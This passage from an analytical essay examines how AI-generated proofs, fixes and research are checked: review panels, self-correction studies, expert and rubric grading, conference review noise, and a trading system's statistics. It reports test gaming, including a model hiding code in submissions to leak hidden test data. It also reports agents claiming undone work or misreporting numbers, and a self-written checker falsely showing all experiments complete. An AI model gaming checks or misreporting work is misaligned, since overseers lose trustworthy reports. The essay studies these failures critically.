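The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. No expert has ruled on the three disputed proofs. GPT-5.4 rejected everything, so its record doesn't show that it can tell a correct proof from an incorrect one. The Claude prover wrote only two of the twelve proofs, so Gemini must have approved at least one that a Gemini prover had written. A rule against agents reviewing work by their own model might have prevented that approval, and so might a second review by Gemini. The study also describes the split votes as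 cases where the panel worked, but all three reviewers returned a verdict only twice, so at least one of the three splits happened without a verdict from Claude.

Split votes are still worth keeping, because models often err together, which makes a dissenting vote especially informative. The system stored only "not approved", which doesn't show whether the reviewers were unanimous. An expert with time to check only three of twelve proofs would do well to start with the disputed ones, at the step that one reviewer accepts and another calls false.

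### Refutations in the library

Of the 93 lemmas added to the library during the runs, 69 came from proof attempts and 24 from reviews of attempts that the panel had just rejected. One of the 24 reads: "Balancing p with ½ − ⅛p gives p = 4/9, not 5/8." The arithmetic is right, but the equation comes from a proof that the reviewer was refuting, so 4/9 may have no bearing on the real problem. The library still presents it to later provers as an established result. Other entries were true but useless, such as one stating that a number between 3/5 and 4/5 exceeds 3/5.

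The extractor followed its instructions. A statement that a proof states and proves is usually safe to keep, but in a refutation it often rests on an assumption that the critic adopts only to show where it leads. Nobody had built a gate for the critics' text because nobody had thought of it as an input. The extractor handled bad proofs much better. The library also held eight attempts from a technical test in which the prover had instructions to invent an argument and claim success. The extractor took an average of 0.25 lemmas from each of these, compared with 3.82 from each genuine attempt.

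The lemmas from reviews did reach other agents. Provers querying the library received 1,469 answers, and 174 of them cited at least one such lemma. Of those 174, 168 went to the GPT-5.4 run, which had produced no reviews of its own and got the lemmas through the library that the runs shared.

The damage this did is unknown. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the runs without these lemmas, and the 26% figure reflects where lemmas came from, not how many are false. The other 69 also came from proofs that nobody had verified. The study treats every review as a refutation, although three were approvals and ten contained no judgment, so a few of the 24 may come from an approving review. The rates are based on only three runs, one problem and twelve verdicts, so they cannot be applied to other systems, but the mechanisms can because they follow from rules that many systems share.

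The simplest fix is to stop extracting lemmas from reviews, but that would lose the good lemmas too. A better fix is to record which agent produced each lemma and from what, and to show that record, such as "derived while refuting attempt 14", whenever a prover retrieves the lemma. When the panel rejects an attempt, the system could also mark every lemma derived from it as provisional. This system already stored the links between attempts and lemmas but never used them for this purpose.

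The supermarket's agents could make the same mistake. A reviewer agent might write that one shop would need only 400 tubs if the sales records measured demand, and then explain why they don't. If the team's shared memory keeps the figure but drops the condition and the explanation, the next forecast may start from 400.

### "Fixed" is also a claim

Agents also rely on each other's reports of finished work. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten such reports on their own platform, where 19 agents share a large collection of solved problems. In 179 announcements over six weeks, a coordinating account had reported ten repairs that were specific changes to the code. Lei and Lei looked for each change in the file that the announcement named and found six of the ten.

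Of the four repairs that make up the remaining 40%, two were in a different file from the one reported and one was in a different directory. The fourth was present in the code, and Lei and Lei could not reconstruct why their check had failed it. So the audit found no repair that was clearly missing. Its timing test is also odd, because a repair passes only if someone modified the file at or after the announcement, and an honest report normally comes after the work.

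Lei and Lei disclose that a human author operates the account that made the announcements, so the audit can't show how often AI agents misreport their repairs. It also checked only the text of the code, not whether the repairs worked. The practical advice still holds. A report that a bug is fixed should name the exact version of the code and include a test that failed before the change and passes after it, so that the next agent can run the test instead of trusting the report.

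### Can a model correct its own reasoning?

The cheapest reviewer is the model that wrote the answer. In 2023 several studies had reported that models improve their answers when someone asks them to look again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that some of these studies had used the right answers to decide when a model should stop revising. They repeated the experiments with and without this help:

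| Model and test | First answers right | After revising only the wrong answers | After one review without the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% |

With an answer key, the model reconsiders only its wrong answers, so it can't spoil the right ones. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right, and reconsidering them all would fix 30% of the wrong ones but spoil 10% of the right ones. With the key, its score rises to 86%. Without the key, it gains six points but loses eight, so its score falls to 78%. An experimenter could report the same ability to revise as a gain of six points or a loss of two, depending on whether the experiment used the key.

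Two other apparent gains disappeared. In one test, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the request for a revision made clear that it had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues put this requirement in the first instruction, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts in its first draft, and a self-review reduced this to 75.1%. In the other test, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers to school mathematics problems. They scored 83.0% with nine responses in total, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

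### Retrying until the answer key accepts

Experiments with teams of agents often give the agents hidden help by using an answer key to judge each attempt. The agents can then retry after a wrong answer without penalty. On a question with four options, a system that picks a new option after each rejection will succeed within four tries even if it is only guessing.

Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, tested how much depends on this judge. Three agents, all running the same model, worked on competition mathematics for up to six rounds. Whenever the third agent agreed, the team submitted its answer to an evaluator that knew the solution. The evaluator either accepted the answer, which ended the run, or rejected it and wrote a hint. They measured recovery, the share of runs that ended correctly after a wrong first answer.

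With Google's Gemma 4 as the model and no assigned roles, the team recovered in 60.9% of such runs. When the agents could not see the evaluator's responses, they recovered in 5.1%, and they never changed their first answer in 84.5% of the runs where it was wrong. Even 5.1% overstates how often the agents would recover on their own, because the evaluator still ended each run as soon as a right answer came up.

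Recovery also depends on how often a team asks for a verdict. A team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer recovered in only 22.2% of its runs. Its reviewer often refused to submit an answer, so the team asked for 1.27 verdicts per run, compared with 3.20 for the team without roles. In a further test on 400 problems, Yang and colleagues kept the roles but submitted the answer in every round, whether or not the reviewer agreed, and recovery rose from 19.8% to 61.3%.

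Yang and colleagues warn that all these recoveries depend on the evaluator's knowledge, and that stopping at the right answer hides any later revision that would have made it wrong. Their results are useful to a team with a reliable test, but are a poor guide for one that forecasts ice cream sales in January and has to decide for itself when to stop.

### Evidence since 2023

A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, largely supported the sceptics. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), it found no successful self-correction that relied on a prompted model's own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. Later experiments show more clearly which tasks those are. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

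Δ = (1 − A)R − AH

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that a revision repairs and H the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision helps only if R/H is greater than A/(1 − A). A model that starts at 50% needs a repair rate just above its spoiling rate, but one that starts at 90% needs a repair rate more than nine times as high.

Among 29 models with publicly available weights, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Some models improved substantially, including Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on school mathematics even though it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. The prompts and settings varied between models, and Zhang tested no leading commercial models.

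Self-correction works best on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logical formulas and asked for true or false values that satisfy them. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. When the models reviewed their answers, they removed about two thirds of the errors on average and turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases, compared with up to 13% on a set of varied reasoning problems. The strongest model in the comparison, Gemini Pro, gained only about a point on expert-level exam questions, too little to rule out chance. In a word game with no single right move, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored slightly worse. The study did not test long reports or programs,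 which are closer to what agents produce.

*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such work with thirteen leading models. Each model had to choose one of four designs for a computer system, using a simulator that the experimenters had given a flaw. The simulator's recommendation was still right in half of the 58 problems and wrong in the other half. The models then reviewed their choices without new evidence. The review helped the strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, return to sound recommendations they had first rejected, but several other models made new errors. Often the review shifted a model's success from one kind of problem to the other more than it raised overall accuracy.

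The unqualified claim from 2023 is therefore out of date. A second look can help when a model checks answers more reliably than it produces them, and recent models sometimes do this even without an explicit rule to check against. But to find out whether a given model does this on a given task, we have to estimate R and H, which requires problems with known answers.

### When the same model writes and reviews

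Giving the review to a fresh copy of the model removes one obstacle, which is that models often overlook mistakes in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites an experiment in which 14 open models failed in this way 64.5% of the time on average. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's answer reduced these failures by 89.3%, so the models were often able to find the mistake but didn't use that ability. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) likewise found that models flag a false claim more readily when it appears to come from an outside source.

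A fresh copy of a model still has the same knowledge and habits. Researchers disagree about whether models generally favour their own work. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a comparison of 20 AI judges in which eight preferred their own texts to other models' texts of equal quality, and nine preferred the other models' texts. Favouring their own mistakes would be more harmful, and *Verification Mirage* (2026) found some evidence of this. On questions about medical images, six models favoured their own answers more strongly, on average, when those answers were wrong.

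*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics system in which one model at first wrote proofs and checked them in separate calls. The checker often missed subtle flaws and accepted too many bad proofs, though the paper gives no figures. As a possible remedy, the checker now receives only the problem and the finished proof. It compares the statement the proof establishes with the problem word by word, looks up every citation and tests the logical structure before it examines individual steps. The prover must also mark the hardest original steps and write them out in full, because models tended to elaborate the easy parts and call the hard ones "clear".

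With GPT-5.5 as both prover and checker, the new version produced 214 candidate proofs for 18 research projects and accepted 17 of them. Mathematicians who specialise in these subjects agreed with all 17 approvals. Using the same model for both roles therefore doesn't always lead to false approvals. But 17 cases are too few to establish a low error rate. Even if they were independent, a checker that is wrong in 16% of its approvals would have a 5% chance of getting all 17 right. An and colleagues also don't report whether any of the 197 rejected candidates were correct.

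Dividing the checker's task may explain part of the improvement. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), one step searches a proof part by part for possible errors, and another receives a single alleged error and decides whether it is real and serious. An open model ranked a valid case above an invalid one 68% of the time when it judged whole proofs and 90% of the time when it judged single alleged errors. Compared with repeated votes on whole proofs, the method sent 46% fewer invalid proofs to experts while wrongly rejecting at most about 5% of the valid ones. It also found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it examined. But setting the method's strictness required proofs already known to be valid. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that a proof that survives such a search may still contain an error that its author and reviewer share.

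This kind of checking can't catch a mistake in the problem itself, as one of QED's successes shows. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a solution to a problem about wave equations and checked it against the problem as written, and the system accepted it in the first round. The experts who had set the problem then saw that the solution was a degenerate case, which their conditions should have excluded. They tightened the conditions, and QED found a solution that met them.

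## Can expert judgment replace ground truth for open-ended research?

The experts could reject QED's degenerate solution to the wave-equation problem because they knew what they had meant to ask. Open-ended research depends heavily on this kind of knowledge. A team of agents can run every experiment without errors and report the numbers accurately, but still test its idea on data too easy to show whether the idea works.

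### Three ways to grade research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways to grade research by AI agents: an automatic metric, blind peer review, and grading by experts who have worked on the same question.

An automatic metric, such as the error rate of a trained model, takes little effort to apply and is repeatable. But someone must choose it in advance, so it can't measure how well an agent picks a hypothesis or notices that an approach has failed. Agents can also raise the score without doing the task. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

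Blind peer review, in which researchers judge a paper without knowing who wrote it, can handle open questions. But the reviewers may have only a few hours and little knowledge of the topic, and NeurIPS, a large AI conference, doesn't expect them to verify every line. An acceptance also doesn't show how many other attempts failed. If each paper from a system has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one in. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports that six agents pursued four research ideas and that three attempts failed. A conference for papers by AI systems accepted the fourth, and a reader who saw only that acceptance would not have known about the failures.

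Experts who have spent months on the same question can judge a paper in far more detail. But each question has few such experts, they usually know who wrote the paper, and they may prefer their own answer.

### Two committees, one paper

In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees to measure how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

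| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers with different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected difference if both committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If two committees each accept a share a of the papers at random, they disagree on

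2a(1 − a)

of them. With the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%, this gives 35.1%. The real committees did better than that, but a second review would still have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Some of these papers could reasonably have gone either way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a decision as consistent if a committee had marked it as movable towards the other's, disagreement fell to 16%. Selecting only the very best papers made the result more arbitrary. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists.

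To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence split the score that reviewer j gives paper i into three parts:

y = f + b + ε

Here f is the quality on which reviewers agree, b is reviewer j's general strictness or generosity, and ε is that reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. The variances of f and ε were almost equal, at 1.28 and 1.27, so after a correction for strictness, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Averaging three reviews should cut the variance of the personal part to a third. The average scores of two committees should then have a correlation of

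1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75

The actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's figure for two individual reviewers. The model therefore probably underestimates how much the committees differed.

Even perfect agreement between committees would not make their decisions right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would always agree if both judged papers by counting references. They also counted the papers' citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05), while among rejected papers, higher scores were associated with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, citations measure influence more than correctness, and accepted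 papers have a narrow range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to see.

Reviews at ICLR, another AI conference, are noisy too. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise from ICLR's ordinary review scores, and its simulation with three reviews per paper reproduces the 2021 NeurIPS disagreement. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) finds that ICLR's noise has since risen but doesn't establish why. At the latest noise level, a process with three reviews per paper would accept 57% of the best quarter of papers, and one with several stages would accept 76%.

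### Asking the people who know the question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted an open-ended test with better graders than a conference provides. In July 2026 they published two "shadow evaluations". In each, agents worked on the central question of an unpublished NeurIPS submission without seeing it, and wrote their own paper. One or more of the submission's authors then graded the agents' paper as a conference reviewer would. The agents could not look up the answer because it was not yet on the web.

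The two questions were how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and how to build a detector that warns when a model for analysing tables receives data unlike its earlier data. For each question, a system running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 of model credits, and further credits for experiments. It could start subagents, search the web and send drafts to several AI reviewers. The researchers fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable final draft, but gave no help with the research.

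| Criterion | Personality paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

Both overall scores mean rejection. The graders found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing almost impenetrable. The detector agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded this paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

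The graders also saw strengths in the agents' work. The literature reviews impressed them, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early ideas. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced a few minor but interesting findings. They might have scored well on an automatic metric for the engineering.

### Good objections, poor responses

One of the AI reviewers was a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. Over many rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the experts' objections:

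| Expert's objection | AI reviewer's objection |
|---|---|
| The main personality traits look hand-picked | The chosen traits are "the friendliest possible case" |
| The measure of a trait may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of wordiness |
| A few failed signals can't show that none works | Six hand-designed statistics can't establish that there is no advantage |

The agents handled these objections poorly. The AI reviews listed the fatal flaws among many small ones, and the agents usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. The detector agent had rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small tests. With another 110 hours available, it wrote a paper about why the detector couldn't work instead of returning to the search. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI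 tool's recommendation to accept early drafts.

The subagent's record doesn't show that it can recognise good research. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. A fairer test would also give it the human authors' own papers, without telling it which ones came from agents.

The study's two questions are too few to show how often agents fail at research. The graders were coauthors of the study, had already chosen their own methods, and knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself beyond human control. These facts could have lowered the scores, but they probably don't explain the rejections, because many of the objections concern faults that other specialists can check.

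The models are also out of date. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol, it found more realistic data but made most of the same mistakes, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. They planned a larger study with newer models. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a republication of an August 2026 *Nature* report, includes an outside expert's objection that tighter controls on the agents would have prevented some of the failures. The group was still improving and testing the system at the time.

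### Writing the standard down first

Grading a finished paper takes an expert days, and the expert may change the standard while reading. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists set the standard before any agent started. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and said what each had to achieve to succeed. One follow-up had to determine how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its results fail. An AI model turned the scientists' conditions into detailed instructions and rubrics (lists of specific questions for a grader). The scientists then made 112 edits to both.

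A submission had to pass three tests. Its claims had to match the work (integrity), it had to include the required files and records (completeness), and it had to meet the scientist's conditions for success (sufficiency). The agents knew all the conditions in advance and had no time limit. Nine agents, each running a different model, attempted all 15 problems. None of the 135 submissions passed all three tests, and 114 failed the integrity test. The table gives results for the four agents that met the most research and record-keeping requirements.

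| Model | Papers that passed the integrity test | Integrity requirements met | Research and record-keeping requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 66.5% | 71.0% |

The score of zero makes the work look worse than it was, because missing one requirement is enough to fail. An agent with an independent 84% chance of meeting each of 20 requirements would meet all 20 only 3% of the time. Poor records were the most common failing, found in 128 submissions, while 83 missed the scientific targets. But even when Lee and colleagues lowered the passing threshold to 90% of the requirements in each test, GPT-6 Astra met the scientists' conditions for success on only four of its 15 problems.

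The integrity failures are more worrying. Agents reported numbers that contradicted the evidence in 85 submissions and claimed work they had not done in 68. Some of this may be carelessness. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its program for launching the experiments left out one setting for all four. It then wrote a checker that took the list of required experiments from the same program, so the checker reported 41 of 41 complete. A checker that used the original plan would have found the four missing experiments.

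Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating in their agents' papers. They looked for attempts to hide or misrepresent results, while Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any serious mismatch between its text, code and records. Kirgis and colleagues had also told the main agent to double-check its subagents' work, and it caught five cases of invented or misreported results.

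### What a rubric can and can't check

A rubric replaces the question "Is this good science?" with smaller questions that a grader can answer from the files, such as whether each number in the paper appears in the logs and whether the agent wrote its plan before it ran the tests. A rubric could also require a test on edited data to show whether the conclusion depends on the evidence. The supermarket chain could ask whether the forecasting program ever saw the sales figures used to test it.

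A rubric is still only a partial oracle. A paper could meet every condition and be dull or mistaken, and the rubric is limited by what the scientist could foresee.

The grader in *Into the Unknown* was itself an AI model, so Lee and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of the scientists, who read anonymous papers by three of the agents. They counted how many of the scientists' criticisms the rubrics covered, and how often the AI grader agreed with the covered ones. The figures are averages across papers:

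| What the scientists judged | Criticisms covered by the rubric | Agreement on the covered criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved the goal | 100% | 100% |
| Its main weaknesses | 97% | 80% |
| Its scientific quality and impact | 89% | 69% |

The first row is based on 41 criticisms, so it provides little evidence about whether the grader would recognise a success. The grader was GPT-6 Astra, which was also the model behind the best agent, and the scientists' sample included none of that agent's papers. The comparison therefore can't rule out that the grader favours its own model's work.

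In one disagreement, a scientist complained of a flaw the rubric had missed, that a paper summarised earlier research without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The grader had rated the same passages as substantive because they compared the method with many others. The scientist did not dispute that the passages made these comparisons, but did not think they gave a reason for the method. Lee and colleagues leave such judgments to experts.

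### One outside check in 24 systems

Most AI research systems have neither an expert nor a scientist's rubric to guide them while they work. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined the published record of 24 such systems. Twenty had released their code, but only nine had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. Only nine reported any method for checking that an idea was new.

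Nine systems also used the results of one experiment to choose the next. Ding and colleagues found that an internal score or something similar guided that choice in seven of them, and that the developers of another had claimed a feedback loop without showing how it worked. Only CAMEO had an externally validated check in its loop. It searches for new materials, uses physical measurements to choose each experiment, and predates agents built on language models. None of the 22 systems from the language-model era had such a check. ChatBattery came close, since chemists made its proposed battery material in a laboratory, but they tested only the final candidate.

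The count depends on a strict definition. FunSearch used a program to test each proposed solution and produced new mathematics, and Ding and colleagues themselves describe it as a success built on automatic verification. A second person who classified ten of the systems from their abstracts agreed with the first on only half of the autonomy levels. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but the survey gives good reason to ask what guides a research system before trusting its conclusions.

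### The argument for a human anchor

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that some human judgment will remain necessary however capable AI becomes. They call any point where outside information or human-authorised standards enter a system an anchor. Their case combines an argument about information with one about authority. The argument about information has three premises:

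1. Two runs can leave exactly the same record inside a system, although the system keeps to its authorised goal in one and departs from it in the other.
2. A monitor inside the system has access only to that record.
3. A monitor gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same record.

Suppose an agent has to update service A, which it reaches through a nickname. If the nickname points to service B instead and every reply looks the same, the agent's record will match that of a correct run. A monitor that reads only this record will judge both runs the same way, so it must be wrong about one of them. Adding monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

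This argument is valid, but it doesn't prove that the missing information must come from a person. An authenticated address would show which service the agent had updated, and a library catalogue can show whether a cited paper exists. The first premise also needs evidence in each case, as Li and colleagues say, because some records contain enough information to decide.

Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always predict whether an AI system will keep its goal. A system could simulate a computer program and change its goal if that program ever stops. Predicting the behaviour of every such system would require predicting whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. The theorem rules out a general certificate of good behaviour for all time, but not checks over a fixed period. It is no reason to prefer human judges, since nobody has shown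 that people can always predict whether a program will stop.

The case for human judgment therefore rests on authority:

1. The system is supposed to serve human purposes.
2. Information can clarify what people want, but it gives nobody the right to set or change the goal.
3. That right belongs to the responsible people or institutions, even if they delegate the work of applying their standard.

People must therefore authorise the goal and any change to it, while machines may do all the routine checking. Someone who thinks an AI system could hold that authority would reject the third premise, which is a claim about legitimacy that no experiment can test. That premise is reasonable for present uses. The supermarket chain has to decide whether an empty freezer is worse than unsold ice cream, even if its agents forecast demand better than any employee. But the right to set a standard doesn't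 make someone good at judging whether the work meets it.

### Experts who disagree, tire or fall behind

If experts disagree, it is unclear whose judgment should stand in for the truth. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one set of reviewers scored one of two papers higher, an independent set preferred the same paper 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure would probably be higher if the same person had scored both papers. But in a NeurIPS survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, even coauthors disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

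Experts can reduce disagreement by judging narrower questions. Two scientists may never agree on whether a result is important, but they can usually agree on whether a number in the paper matches the log. When they disagree about importance, averaging their scores can hide a real difference in values.

Experts also have limited time and attention. At NeurIPS in 2014, reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter and gave higher scores, though the reviewers were less confident. Li and colleagues offer a way to calculate how often someone should check a long task. If each step is right with probability at least p, given that the earlier steps were right, and each stretch of work should be free of errors with probability at least τ, the longest stretch between checks is

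L = ln τ / ln p

rounded down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, this gives 13 steps. A task of 100 steps then needs eight checks. If the checker corrects 99% of the faulty stretches and never spoils a good one, the chance that an error gets past any check is at most 3.8%. If a tired checker corrects only 80%, the same formula gives a limit of 56%.

People sometimes spoil good work, too. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two alone. An expert's verdicts therefore need testing like any other oracle's. Companies can save expert time by having experts grade a sample and using those grades to correct an AI judge.

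Expert judgment is hardest to rely on when the work surpasses the expert's own. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models with a leading political scientist and found that the latest models surpassed the scientist's published work in study design but mostly failed to choose better questions. An expert can sometimes recognise a better design without being able to produce it, just as a mathematician can follow a proof someone else found. The shadow evaluations can't show how far this ability extends, because the agents' papers had flaws their graders could easily see. Once agents design better studies than their graders do, a rejection may reflect the grader's limits. A correct prediction of future events would then be stronger evidence than another expert's approval.

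## What does a failure in the real world reveal about its cause?

Real-world results can test work that reviewers can no longer judge, but someone still has to interpret those results. This can be difficult, as it was with QuantPits, a system for trading Chinese shares. AI agents write much of its software under human direction. It has traded the money of its two owners, Kun Liu and Liqun Chen, since July 2024, and they published papers about it in April and October 2026.

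In *OOM-RL* (short for "Out-of-Money Reinforcement Learning"), Liu and Chen (2026) propose using financial loss to judge the work of AI agents. A model may tell human reviewers what they like to hear, and a coding agent may find a way around its tests, but a bad trade loses money however well the agents defend it. Reinforcement learning normally adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in response to rewards and penalties, but Liu and Chen trained no weights. After a loss, people worked out what had probably gone wrong and described it to a model in a structured prompt, and the agents then changed the code.

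People also made the most important change themselves. After discussing the early losses with a model, they switched the system from daily to weekly trading. They also kept a veto over every trade. The paper calls the system's changes "spontaneous", but the agents learned of the market results only through a human explanation, which could be wrong.

### Did trading costs cause the first losses?

In simulations from April to June 2024, which left out trading costs, the agents favoured strategies that traded shares worth 67 times their capital each year (a turnover of 6,700%). When the system began trading real money every day, it gained only 2.16% in four months, and at one point it had fallen 16.86% from its peak. Liu and Chen blame friction, meaning fees and slightly worse prices in real trading, which they put at about 0.08% for each purchase or sale.

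If the live system traded as much as the simulated one, the yearly cost depends on how the simulation counted turnover. Counting every purchase and sale separately gives

67 × 0.08% = 5.4% of capital

and counting a purchase and the later sale as one round trip gives

67 × 2 × 0.08% = 10.7% of capital

Either is a heavy burden, but the shortfall was larger. Investors usually split a portfolio's return into a part that follows the market and a remainder called alpha:

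portfolio's return = α + β × market's return + noise

Beta (β) measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, and QuantPits had a beta of 0.74 in this phase. The CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, rose at an annual rate of 48%, so the system's market exposure alone should have earned about 36% a year. The system earned 11%, which leaves an alpha of −25%. Friction accounts for between a fifth and just over two fifths of that gap. At 0.08% per trade, friction would explain the whole gap only if the system had traded about 1.2 times its capital every day. Friction explains even less of the 16.86% fall, because it would have cost between 1.6% and 3.1% of capital over the phase's 73 trading days.

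A sudden rally could also explain the failure. According to Bloomberg's *China's Biggest Stock Buying Frenzy in Years Overwhelms Exchange* (2024), the CSI 300 gained 16% in one week of late September, after the government announced economic stimulus measures. The National (2024) put the gain for the whole month at 21%. The index gained only about 14% over the entire phase, so a system that held the wrong shares in that one week would have fallen far behind, regardless of fees. The rush of orders caused delays at the Shanghai exchange, and several Chinese funds that trade by computer model lost heavily, but there is no evidence that either problem affected QuantPits.

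Trading less often was probably still a sensible change, since it saves money in any market. But better results afterwards can't confirm that friction caused the losses, because the market had changed too.

### How little 94 trading days prove

The first paper's best results come from the 94 trading days between October 2025 and February 2026, when the system had a Sharpe ratio of 2.06, which is very good if it lasts. The Sharpe ratio measures return per unit of risk. It is the average return minus that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the returns, and is usually stated as a yearly figure.

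The average and the standard deviation are both estimates, and Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how uncertain this makes the ratio. For n independent daily returns with a daily ratio s, the standard error, as *Optimal Dynamic Strategies on Gaussian Returns* (2019) gives it, is

√((1 + s²/2) / n)

A year has about 252 trading days, so a yearly ratio of 2.06 corresponds to a daily ratio of 2.06/√252, or 0.13. With n = 94, the standard error is 0.104 per day, or about 1.6 per year, so the true yearly ratio could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.2 to 5.3. A strategy with a true ratio of zero would reach 2.06 or more in about one in ten periods of this length.

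For ordinary ratios, the standard error after y years is close to 1/√y. A strategy with a true ratio of 1 therefore needs about four years before its expected result stands two standard errors above zero:

1 = 2/√y, so y = 4

Investors have to wait longer for evidence that a strategy's ratio exceeds a threshold higher than zero. *Is it a great Autonomous FX Trading Strategy* (2021) points out that the necessary record lengthens as the required ratio approaches the observed one. By the same rule of thumb, showing that a strategy's ratio is above 0.5 would take 16 years if its true ratio were 1.

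Short records are also sensitive to trading costs and delays. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, ran 12 trading policies, five of them based on language models, on the same artificial price paths. In volatile markets with two assets, the Sharpe ratio rankings under near-perfect trading and under ordinary costs and delays had a correlation of only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order. For rankings by total return, the correlation was 0.70. A short delay changes which returns a portfolio receives, which can considerably alter its estimated risk even if the final balance barely changes. Each run had only 12 decisions, so the effect on a 94-day record is probably smaller.

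The estimated alpha for the 94 days was 30% a year. An ordinary regression gives it a p-value of 0.09, meaning that an estimate at least this far from zero would occur 9% of the time if the true alpha were zero. A method that allows for correlation between nearby days gives 0.03. Whether the returns pass the usual 5% test depends on the method, and neither p-value accounts for how these 94 days were selected from a longer record. Over all 402 days in the first paper, the system earned 18.0% a year with an alpha of 2.8%, while the index earned 21.2%.

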